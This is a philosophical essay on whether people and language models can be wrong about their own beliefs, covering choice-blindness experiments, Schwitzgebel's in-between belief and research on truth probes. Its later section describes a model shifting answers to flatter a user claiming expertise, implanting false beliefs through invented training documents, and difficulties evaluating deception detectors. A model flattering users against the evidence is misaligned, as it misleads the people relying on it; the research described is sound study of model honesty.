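Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that no experimental programme had followed it up. They had begun one at Lund University in Sweden. In a 2005 study, they showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. According to UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence*, people detected only 13 per cent of these switches immediately and mentioned about another 10 per cent later. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this "choice blindness".

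A preference between two strangers' faces is hardly a conviction. But Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and proceeded as follows:

1. Each person rated 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One statement was that the government ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.
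2. When the person turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper and uncovered new versions of some statements. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the person's rating was unchanged.
3. The researchers asked the person to read out three of the statements and explain the ratings. Two of the three now expressed the opposite of the person's original opinion.

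People corrected slightly under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the statement. But 69 per cent of people accepted at least one, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said, as judged by three raters who didn't know the original answers. People accepted nearly a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at one end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at catching reversals than the rest.

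*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the reversed opinions lasted. In the study, 140 people filled in a political questionnaire on a tablet, which moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. The participants accepted 52 per cent of the altered answers. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows the share of ratings on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

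| What happened to the original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet altered it and the person accepted the change | 73% | 41% |
| The tablet altered it and the person corrected the change | 10% | 10% |
| The tablet left it alone | 11% | 12% |

Half of the participants also had to give reasons for the answers they saw. When they accepted an altered answer, their opinions moved about ten points further on a 100-point scale than those of participants who had only read the answer aloud. In a second experiment with 232 people, Strandberg and colleagues found the same effects.

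Suppose that a man first says the state should run the schools, and ten minutes later explains why it shouldn't. He is certainly wrong about what he answered. There are at least three accounts of what he believes:

- He believed that the state should run them, and has changed his mind without noticing, like the essay-writers. He is then wrong only about his past belief.
- He never had a settled belief about it. If he thought that he was reporting one when he first answered, he was wrong about his belief at that time.
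- He still believes that the state should run them. If he now sincerely says that he believes the opposite, he is wrong about his present belief.

The table suggests that all three may occur. Many people kept the new opinion for a week, which fits a change of mind. Many others went back to their old one, so they may have held it throughout, though they could also have changed their minds twice. We can't tell these people apart from the experiment's results, because their opinions were measured only by more ratings. It would have helped to know how they voted, or whether they were surprised when a friend reminded them of their old view.

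People may also notice the switches but not mention them. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. Eight times, the computer displayed the picture they had rejected, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. They objected to 56 per cent of the switches. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants identified 83 per cent of the switches they had let pass. Ten people had never objected, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten had still given reasons for choices they hadn't made.

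This is strong evidence for colour photographs, but when the researchers showed black-and-white faces to 23 other people, participants picked out only 29 per cent of the switches they had let pass, and about a third of the trials they picked out had no switch. Their pupils widened at the switches whether or not they said anything, but they may have reacted without knowing what had happened. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more switches when the experimenter seems less reliable, so some participants probably stay silent out of deference. Deference alone less easily explains why someone would still give the opposite political opinion a week later, on a fresh sheet of paper.

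Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people can be wrong about what they recently thought, but only suggestive evidence that they can be wrong about what they think now. It also shows how an avowal can turn into a report. A man might see the mark on his questionnaire, conclude that he must be against state schools, and then look for his reasons. He would be treating his own answer as an observer would. *Depolarizing American voters*, which describes a similar experiment, proposes that participants arrive at their explanations this way.

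### Interpreting oneself as one interprets others

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people *always* find out what they believe by interpretation. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that each of us has a single system for understanding minds, which evolved to work out what other people are thinking. It can draw on whatever we see, hear and feel, including mental images and the words we say silently to ourselves. It has no direct access to our judgements, decisions or beliefs, so it has to infer them.

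Suppose a woman waiting at a station silently says "he'll be late". On Carruthers's view, she takes this to express a belief that her brother will be late, just as a friend would on hearing her say it aloud. She interprets the words too quickly to notice that she is doing so. But the same words could express a worry, or be something she is rehearsing to tell her mother, so in principle she could misunderstand them.

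This is more plausible than Ryle's version, because she has much more evidence than her outward behaviour. It also explains why she doesn't say "I seem to believe he'll be late". If she isn't aware of interpreting herself, she has no reason to sound tentative. The view is also more radical than Gertler's. Gertler doubts that a fresh judgement reveals what someone already believed, but Carruthers denies that people have direct access even to the judgement. If he is right, people can be mistaken about their judgements as well as their lasting beliefs.

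Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people invent explanations and sincerely believe they are reporting what went on in their minds. If people usually had direct access to their thoughts, he argues, they ought to notice when they were only guessing. This is suggestive, but a faculty can have gaps that its owner doesn't notice. People rarely notice the blind spot in each eye, for example, though they see well with the rest of the eye.

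In the studies of homes and films, the choosers knew more than people who had watched all their choices. Carruthers could attribute this to the choosers' silent comments, such as "that kitchen is horrible", which the observers hadn't heard. As long as he allows such comments as evidence, an advantage over observers can't refute him. It would be stronger evidence against him if people could report judgements that they had never put into words or pictures, and that their circumstances gave them no reason to expect.

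Whether Carruthers is right may not matter much for deciding how far to trust people. A good interpreter with plenty of evidence will usually be correct, and people have more evidence about themselves than about anyone else. But his view does predict that they will go wrong when their circumstances or their own words point to a belief they don't have, as a forged answer in their own handwriting does.

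### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

Psychologists have also asked people to predict attitudes they might not want to admit. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone sorts faces and words when, for example, black faces and pleasant words share a key. If she is slower at this than when white faces and pleasant words share a key, she is scored as having an implicit preference for white people. In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results for several social groups before taking the tests, and their predictions were surprisingly accurate. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi repeated this in 2023 with about 8,000 people and a much wider range of topics. People again predicted their results well, and much better than observers who knew only their demographic details, although they did so partly by inferring from other things they knew about themselves.

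So people know more about these attitudes than psychologists once supposed. But quickly associating one thing with another isn't the same as believing something. Someone may reject an association she has absorbed from films and newspapers, so predicting her score accurately doesn't show that she knows what she believes about race.

Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She is convinced that all races are equally intelligent, and argues for this sincerely and vehemently. Yet she has a bias that goes well beyond slow key-presses. On the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. When one of them says something clever, she is more surprised than if a white student had said it. Her bias also affects her grading, and she expects less wit from a cashier who is black. She may know all this about herself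 and try to correct it.

He adds two other cases. Kaipeng accepts the Stoics' arguments that death is not bad, and judges so whenever he thinks about it, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. Ben reads an e-mail saying the bridge he drives over to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives to the bridge, smacks himself on the forehead, and does the same the day after. He also asks his wife to collect the dry-cleaning, forgetting that his new route goes past the shop.

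None of them is insincere. Juliet thinks that the races are equally intelligent even when she is alone in her study. If she were insincere, she would tell her colleagues this while privately thinking otherwise. But some philosophers say that a person sincerely asserts something only if she believes it. On that definition, Juliet would be insincere if she turned out not to believe that the races are equally intelligent. Schwitzgebel suggests that sincerity might require only that she *judge* what she says to be true. That seems better, because she isn't trying to mislead anyone.

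Weakness of will differs from Juliet's case. A smoker may believe that cigarettes are ruining his lungs and light one anyway. He isn't surprised when his doctor finds damage, he urges his children not to start, and he would bet on living longer if he quit. Only his smoking conflicts with his belief, and a craving explains that. No temptation explains why Juliet's whole way of seeing her students conflicts with her belief. She draws conclusions about who is clever and is surprised when she is wrong, and Price thought surprise was about the best evidence of belief. Schwitzgebel allows that some cases people call weakness of will may be like Juliet's, if the lapses are varied enough and include inferences and judgements as well as actions.

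Schwitzgebel's own theory explains why such cases are hard to classify. He thinks that believing something consists of dispositions of three kinds:

- Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to say and do things, such as giving a black student's essay the grade it deserves.
- Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to draw conclusions, for instance that a black applicant is as likely as any other to be the best.
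- Phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have certain experiences, including silent thoughts and feelings such as surprise.

In both her private thought and her public behaviour, Juliet has some dispositions that fit a belief in equality and some that don't. Her outrage at openly racist remarks is as spontaneous as her low expectations of the cashier. Schwitzgebel compares her to a computer that rarely crashes except just after printing. Someone can call it stable if they want to play games on it, but not if they want to print a dissertation. The most accurate way to describe it is to say when it crashes, without using the word "stable".

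### Five verdicts on Juliet

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she judges. For them, belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls an automatic, habitual response an "alief". In her best-known example, a visitor on a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon trembles although she is sure the glass will hold. She believes she is safe, but has an alief that she is in danger. She would change her mind at once if the staff told her the glass had cracked, but no amount of reassurance stops her trembling. Zimmerman adds that it would be strange to call someone like Ben ignorant, or to try to argue him into accepting that the bridge is closed.

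But habits respond to evidence too, and considered opinions often don't. Schwitzgebel points out that when he parks in a new place, he soon starts walking in the right direction without thinking. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, imagines a baseball fielder who sees the ball in the air and can't say where it will land, but runs to the right spot. He also imagines a man who defends eating meat, whatever he hears about the industry, until he visits a slaughterhouse. Reflection can even make people respond less well to evidence. In a 1999 study that Marley-Payne cites, basketball experts predicted a result less accurately if they had to analyse their reasons first.

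These examples defeat the argument that only considered judgements respond to evidence well enough to be beliefs, but they don't show that there are no aliefs. Schwitzgebel agrees that the visitor on the walkway believes that the glass will hold, because her trembling is an isolated exception. The word "alief" describes her reaction well, but it describes Juliet's reactions badly because they include opinions about particular people, which influence whom she hires.

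David Hunter takes the opposite view. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. On his account, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, but is alienated from this belief, as a smoker may be from a craving he wishes he didn't have. Her students might well see her this way. Hunter's account implies that she could truthfully say "I believe that they are less intelligent, but they aren't", which has the same form as Moore's second example. Moore's sentences can be true, so this objection isn't decisive. A stronger objection is that Juliet's arguments, her votes and her outrage are also things she does, so her conduct as a whole doesn't favour the racist belief as clearly as Hunter needs.

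Darrell Rowbottom suggests that the beliefs of people like Juliet change with their situation. This fits Ben fairly well. He believes the bridge is closed when he reads the e-mail, has stopped believing it by the time he is driving, and believes it again when he sees the barrier. But the suggestion doesn't settle what Juliet believes when she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race or intelligence. She can also have conflicting reactions at once, as when she underrates a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

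The last definite answer is that Juliet believes both things. Schwitzgebel tentatively attributes this view to Gertler. He objects that saying "she believes both" is confusing unless we specify in which respects she acts like an egalitarian and in which she doesn't, and that it adds nothing once we have. He also thinks the two patterns of dispositions conflict too much for anyone to have both in full. A representationalist could reply that Juliet has two stored representations, each guiding different behaviour. Schwitzgebel answers that a representation counts as a belief only if it is properly integrated with the rest of the mind, and that neither of hers is.

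He himself thinks Juliet is in between. Part of his argument is practical. If we say people believe whatever they sincerely judge, we make it too easy for them to assume they have no racist beliefs. He also uses himself as an example. He says he values his family more than his work, yet he leaves home early, returns late, and takes more pleasure in his growing reputation than in his son's successes at school. When he asks whether he really believes his family matters more, the best answer seems to be "kind of". This is a good reason to describe people carefully, but it won't persuade someone who thinks there is a definite fact in Juliet's mind about what she believes, even if it may be useful to talk as if there weren't.

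Suppose Juliet says, "I believe that the races are equally intelligent" and "I don't believe that they are unequal". Whether she is right depends on which of the five verdicts is correct.

| Verdict | "I believe that they are equal" | "I don't believe that they are unequal" |
|---|---|---|
| She believes what she judges (Zimmerman, Gendler) | True | True |
| She believes what her conduct shows (Hunter) | False | False |
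| Her belief shifts (Rowbottom) | True when she is arguing for equality, false at some other times | True when she is arguing for equality, false at some other times |
| She believes both (Gertler) | True | False |
| She is in between (Schwitzgebel) | Not quite right, and not simply wrong | Not quite right, and not simply wrong |

Only Hunter's view implies that Juliet is simply wrong when she says she believes in equality, so only his view makes her a clear counterexample to infallibility. Even then, she is wrong only if she is unaware of what her conduct reveals. If she knows what it reveals and accepts Hunter's theory, she will correctly say that she has a racist belief and wishes she didn't. On Gertler's view, Juliet is right about the belief she avows and wrong about the one she denies, so her case is consistent with infallibility but not with self-intimation. On Rowbottom's view, her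 statement is probably true whenever she makes it, because talking about equality puts her in the situation where she believes in it. She is wrong if she assumes that she believes it all day.

On Schwitzgebel's view, Juliet's statement is inaccurate in the same way as calling the computer stable. She might also say that she believes in equality but reread black students' essays in case she has been unfair. If thinking that one believes something is also a matter of having many dispositions, she may then only partly think that she believes in equality.

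Zimmerman, Hunter and the others could agree about everything Juliet would ever say, do, think and feel, and still reach five different verdicts about what she believes. Watching her for longer would therefore not settle their disagreement, although it would show us how she is going to treat her next black student, which is what that student needs to know.

Ben's wife might well say "You *know* the bridge is closed", and Schwitzgebel agrees, though he thinks Ben only partly believes it. Like Ryle, he takes knowing to be a capacity and believing to be a tendency. Ben has the capacity to get the answer right but lacks a steady tendency to use it. If Schwitzgebel is right, knowing something doesn't require fully believing it, and Stalnaker's axiom Kp → Bp is false of forgetful people.

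### Convictions and capitals

People who answer "I don't know" to Stokhof's question about the afterlife may be unsure about themselves rather than about the afterlife. A woman might conclude, each time she weighs the arguments, that the dead live on, yet grieve for her mother as though she will never see her again. If she then says "I don't know whether I believe in an afterlife", she is responding to the mismatch between her judgement and her grief, rather than asking for more evidence about the afterlife.

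Grief alone wouldn't show that she lacks the belief, since people cry at airports when someone is leaving for only a year. The evidence would be stronger if she also never imagined a reunion, found no comfort in the idea, and was startled when a friend mentioned it. Whether she has the belief would then be as hard to decide as it is in Juliet's case, and her "I don't know" would be a reasonable answer.

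It is hard to imagine the same thing happening with the belief that Amsterdam is the capital of the Netherlands. That belief involves a few dispositions, such as giving the right answer in a quiz, and they nearly always go together. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who learns that John has replaced Georgia as head of department is at once disposed to take questions to John, put forms in his pigeonhole and look for him in the head's office. With the beliefs that matter most to people morally, the dispositions don't all change together. Someone may decide in an afternoon that his students deserve respect but take years to stop interrupting them.

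A belief is more likely to be in between when it has to change many old habits and feelings, and religious and moral convictions usually have to. This doesn't depend on subject matter alone. That a bridge is closed is as plain a fact as the name of a capital, yet Ben can't take it into account when he drives. And a moral opinion about a practice that someone will never encounter may involve nothing more than what she would say about it.

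People also use moral avowals to commit themselves. When a man says he believes his students deserve respect, he is partly undertaking to treat them respectfully, as Moran and Bilgrami would point out. Schwitzgebel agrees, and adds that a person has to live up to such a statement to make it true. The man will fully believe what he said if he works at it until listening to his students comes naturally. If he makes no effort, they can fairly complain that he never really believed it, even though he was sincere when he said it.

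## Looking for beliefs inside language models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can look at everything inside a language model, whereas Juliet's colleagues can only judge whether she believes in equality from what she says and how she treats her students. The model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists in a series of steps called layers, and uses the final list to calculate how probable each possible next token is. The numbers it computes along the way are called its activations. Researchers can record them, change them, and run the model again from exactly the same state.

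Some critics think there are no beliefs to find, because a language model only predicts the next token. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say these critics commit the "redescription fallacy" by mistaking the task a model was trained on for a full description of what it does. Keeping track of who was in the house, for instance, would help a model predict the next line of a detective story. They also deny that language models are literally like Block's machine, since models write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text and can memorise only a limited amount. So a model may well contain the shared internal states that Block's machine lacked.

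Economists can pay people in a way that gives them a reason to report their beliefs honestly. Suppose a woman reports a credence of x that it will rain, and they pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real credence is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents for saying so, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain of rain. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it, as the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). They add that a model does little besides produce text, although models that write and run programs now give researchers more behavior to observe. They therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the model marks statements as true or false and uses the marks to work out what to write.

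### Training a probe without an answer key

The usual tool is a probe, a classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which researchers can record exactly. Neuroscientists train similar classifiers on brain scans, but each point in a scan typically averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

Probes have worked well on simpler things than belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the rules or show a board. Using the model's activations, probes could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

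Li and colleagues could check their probes against the real board, but nobody has a similar record of what a model believes. Researchers can train a probe on statements labelled true or false, but it then learns to predict what is *true*, which differs from what the model believes wherever the model is mistaken. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, as follows:

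1. They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write two statements, one answering yes and the other no.
2. They record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average for all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the probe can't simply detect which word was used.
3. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This number is p⁺ for the "yes" statement and p⁻ for the "no" statement.
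4. They adjust the weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The activations can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far the point lies along it. The part of the formula before the plus sign is smallest when the two numbers sum to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The part after it is smallest when one of the numbers is close to zero. Without this second part, the probe could give every statement and its negation 0.5.

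| p⁺ | p⁻ | Penalty for not summing to one | Penalty for lack of confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The formula does not take into account whether a statement such as "cats are mammals" is true. The method sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true, so Burns and colleagues tried both labellings and reported the higher accuracy. On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer.

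Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The probe's accuracy did not fall, so it seemed to detect what a model "knew" even when the model gave a different answer.

### True, or widely asserted

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on a different model, LLaMA 30b, using simple sentences and their negations. The probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, little better than chance. In two of the three layers tested, they had learned to detect negation. They gave sentences without "not" average scores of at least 0.97, and sentences with it less than 0.04, whether or not the sentences were true. The method subtracts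 averages, which should have prevented this but didn't.

Someone may find a better way to disguise the word "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann accept. Their more general objection is that many features besides truth satisfy the formula. Let x be any statement, and let C mean that most people believe x. Since the probabilities of any claim and its denial sum to one,

Pr(x and C) + Pr(not-x or not-C) = 1.

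A probe that detected "true and commonly believed", or one that detected what people widely assert, could therefore achieve as low a loss as one that detected truth. For example, people often say that goldfish forget everything after a few seconds, which is false. A probe that detected what people widely assert would give this statement a number near one and its negation a number near zero, so the loss would be tiny. A language model could plausibly contain the information such a probe needs, because representing what people say would help the model predict human writing.

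Requiring the probe's numbers to obey all the laws of probability, not only the one about negation, would exclude some features but not enough. A feature that tracks what is true in a complete and consistent story where cats are reptiles would still pass.

Using labels doesn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann reconstructed Azaria and Mitchell's method of training probes on labelled statements. The probes were right about scientific facts more than 80 per cent of the time, but their accuracy on negations of such facts was between 37 and 60 per cent. More varied training would probably help with negation. But researchers can only label statements whose truth nobody disputes, and most of those are also widely accepted and easy to look up. Researchers often can't confidently label the statements that would separate truth from popularity.

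Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor makes excellent forecasts by predicting the opposite of whatever his uncle predicts. He gets all his information from his uncle, but his forecasts aren't what his uncle believes, as we can see from the shares his uncle buys.

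### Four standards for a belief

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model ought to know. This still allows for false beliefs, especially on difficult subjects.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and doesn't depend on wording. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup".
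- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way a believer relies on beliefs, to work out what to write.

The probes trained on labelled facts were accurate, at least on sentences without negations, but they were not coherent, because their numbers for a statement and its negation did not sum to one. The numbers from probes trained by Burns's method on LLaMA did sum to one, but they did not indicate which of the two sentences was true.

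Uniformity is the most questionable standard. A model might track the truth about cities in one way and the truth about numbers in another, and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of belief. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because researchers need it to find out what a model believes about questions whose answers they don't know. That justifies looking for a uniform representation, but it doesn't seem to justify denying that the model believes what it relies on, since its beliefs shouldn't depend on how well we can measure them.

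To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A similar test for belief might use a prompt in which someone is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the model recommends the umbrella, researchers could then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation.

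This works only because the prompt states what the person wants. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs can help a model either inform people or deceive them, and that its output would be very different in each case. Chisholm and Geach found the same difficulty in the man who leaves his umbrella at home. Researchers can avoid it in a simple test by stating a goal, but they can't do that every time a model is used.

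### How recent models fare

Later probes do much better on plain facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes one that classified 94 per cent of unambiguous statements correctly, using activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that a probe's performance depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. In a similar 32-layer model, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers they scored close to zero on negated sentences, which means they almost always ranked the false ones higher. This reversal disappeared by the middle layers. Early layers may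 encode that Paris and Australia don't go together before the model has processed the "not" in "Paris is not in Australia".

This suggests that some failures of coherence come from looking too early in the computation. That can't explain all of them, because Levinstein and Herrmann looked at the last few layers of their older model. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes became less reliable when the model had to count or do arithmetic to assess a statement. People's reports of their beliefs are similar in one respect. A person can say at once what she believes about Paris but may have to work out what she thinks of a long sum. If she had no opinion until she worked it out, it would be wrong to look for an earlier belief.

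In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested uniformity in the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of example together did well on each of them, so there is a direction that meets the standard of uniformity.

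The general direction apparently fails the standard of use. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the model's activations along it made performance slightly worse, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident of correct answers relative to incorrect ones. So the general direction may accurately record what is true without the model relying on it, like the investor's forecasts.

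The flattering answers are also hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues treat the model's original answer as its true belief and the later one as a lie. But the model may have changed its mind, as a student might after hearing that a mathematician disagrees. If so, the later answer wasn't a lie, and a probe for falsehood gave the correct result by not flagging it.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards and reached a more favourable conclusion. Large models did well on accuracy, and coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that held across subjects, as uniformity requires. Pushing activations along these directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of use. The results were most encouraging for individual attention heads, the components that move information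 between tokens.

This seems to conflict with Ying and colleagues' findings about use, but changing a model's behaviour is easier than showing that it uses a representation as a belief. A blow to the head also changes a person's behaviour, but it doesn't show which parts of her brain hold her beliefs. The umbrella test is more demanding because it requires a particular change that would make sense only if the model no longer took umbrellas to be useful. Until models pass tests like that on many subjects, the evidence for use will remain weaker than the evidence for accuracy.

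### Beliefs put there on purpose

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then look for it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer rejected an offer in 2022, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: stating the claim in the prompt, editing the parts of the model that seem to store the fact, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

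They then tested how deeply the model held each claim. After training on documents about baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, it had to write code for a smart oven and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. These tests fit Ryle's and Price's accounts of belief, in which a believer draws on what she believes even in tasks that don't mention it. Models trained on the documents or given the prompt generally passed, except on absurd claims, but models that had been edited directly mostly failed.

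Only the training on documents produced claims that survived a challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer according to what it really believed, and they had another model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents usually defended it unless it was absurd. Having a trained model reason for longer didn't consistently weaken its support for the claim either.

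One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a student did this, Schwitzgebel would probably say she only partly believed the law. A representationalist might say she had stored both the inverse cube law and the correct one, and that each task had called up a different law.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes. A standard probe, trained on ordinary facts, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that appeared only in the prompt, which models often abandoned under pressure. One explanation is that the probe detects what is true in the situation the prompt describes, much as a reader of Sherlock Holmes keeps track of what is true in the story. Slocum and colleagues concluded that these models did not deeply believe the claims,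 based partly on the models' behavior, which contradicted the standard probe.

They therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, trained probes to separate true from false on every subject but one, and tested them on the remaining subject. The probes detected most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. The model may still have believed the claims that the probes detected. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording rather than disbelief.

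A belief should also affect related beliefs and leave unrelated ones alone. *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 3-billion-parameter model in which implanted claims spread to related beliefs but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs steadier, but the claims didn't always spread as far. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model once to treat anything in a marked part of the prompt as fact, so that it wouldn't need separate training on each claim. On some tests this worked nearly as well as separate training, but on others it fell short.

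Researchers could check their probes on a model trained to hold particular beliefs, if they knew the training had worked. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that finding this out requires the same methods they would use to discover any other belief. The model might also be playing a role, or hold the claim only in some contexts. Implanted claims are therefore good test cases, but they don't give researchers an independent way to know what the model believes.

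### What finding a belief would prove

Suppose that researchers found a representation that met all four standards. Whether they had found a belief would still depend on what beliefs are.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who criticised Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism in 2018, think that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a structured mental representation. Which relation depends on what psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. They think a theory of belief should explain the pattern of dispositions. If one stored representation contributes to all the tendencies of Ryle's skater, that would explain why they come and go together, whereas mentioning his belief doesn't explain why the pattern exists if the belief simply *is* the pattern.

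They also hold that people store beliefs in separate compartments, so someone can believe two things that contradict each other. This would let them give a definite answer in many of the cases that Schwitzgebel calls in-between.

A dispositionalist can reply that her view allows for something inside the skater that explains his tendencies. Sugar's molecular structure explains why it dissolves, but calling sugar soluble only means that it dissolves when put in water. The representationalist's argument is strongest if a single kind of internal state explains most beliefs, and weaker if many different internal arrangements can produce the same tendencies, as the differences between brains and language models suggest they might.

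On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, a probe could provide direct evidence that a model believes something, because having the representation is part of believing it. The probe wouldn't be enough by itself, since the representation would also have to behave like a belief when the model learned something new or met an objection. The tests on implanted claims give some evidence about that behavior. But psychologists discovered the laws of how beliefs behave by studying people, and it isn't clear how closely a model has to follow them to count as believing something.

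Goldstein and Levinstein agree only partly with the representationalists. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation: internal states must carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. But they think that having beliefs also requires stable dispositions to act, and that the evidence about these is suggestive but inconclusive. If they are right, the Othello model could represent the whole board without having any beliefs about the game.

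*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a model that meets suitable functional or representational conditions has a real mental state, though one that may lack some of the richness of human belief. This view seems reasonable, as long as people who say "the model believes it" remember which conditions they have checked.

For a dispositionalist, a probe's results matter only as a guide to what the model is disposed to do. Schwitzgebel replies that only these surface dispositions settle what anyone believes. The probe's results could still be very valuable. Suppose a model acts in every test as though cakes bake at 450°F, but a probe can distinguish this claim from everything else the model has learned. A representationalist may suspect that the model doesn't really believe it. A dispositionalist has no reason to say so yet, but has a reason to look for a situation in which the model would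 act differently. Slocum and colleagues worry that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the training method might notice this difference itself and infer that the claim was false.

A reliable probe would also let researchers check a model's statement "I believe it" without further words or behavior from the model, which they cannot do with Juliet. Some experiments on introspection already compare a model's reports with its activations.

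## What a language model's statements about its own beliefs are worth

Researchers can compare a model's statement "I believe it" with the result of a probe, but they also need to know what they could learn from the statement. On Wittgenstein's view, a pupil who answers "I believe it's Paris" tells his teacher no more about himself than one who answers "Paris". McGinn explains that Wittgenstein thought this would be true even if people added "I believe" specifically to tell listeners about themselves. Even then, a pupil who said "I believe it's Paris, and it isn't so" would be contradicting himself.

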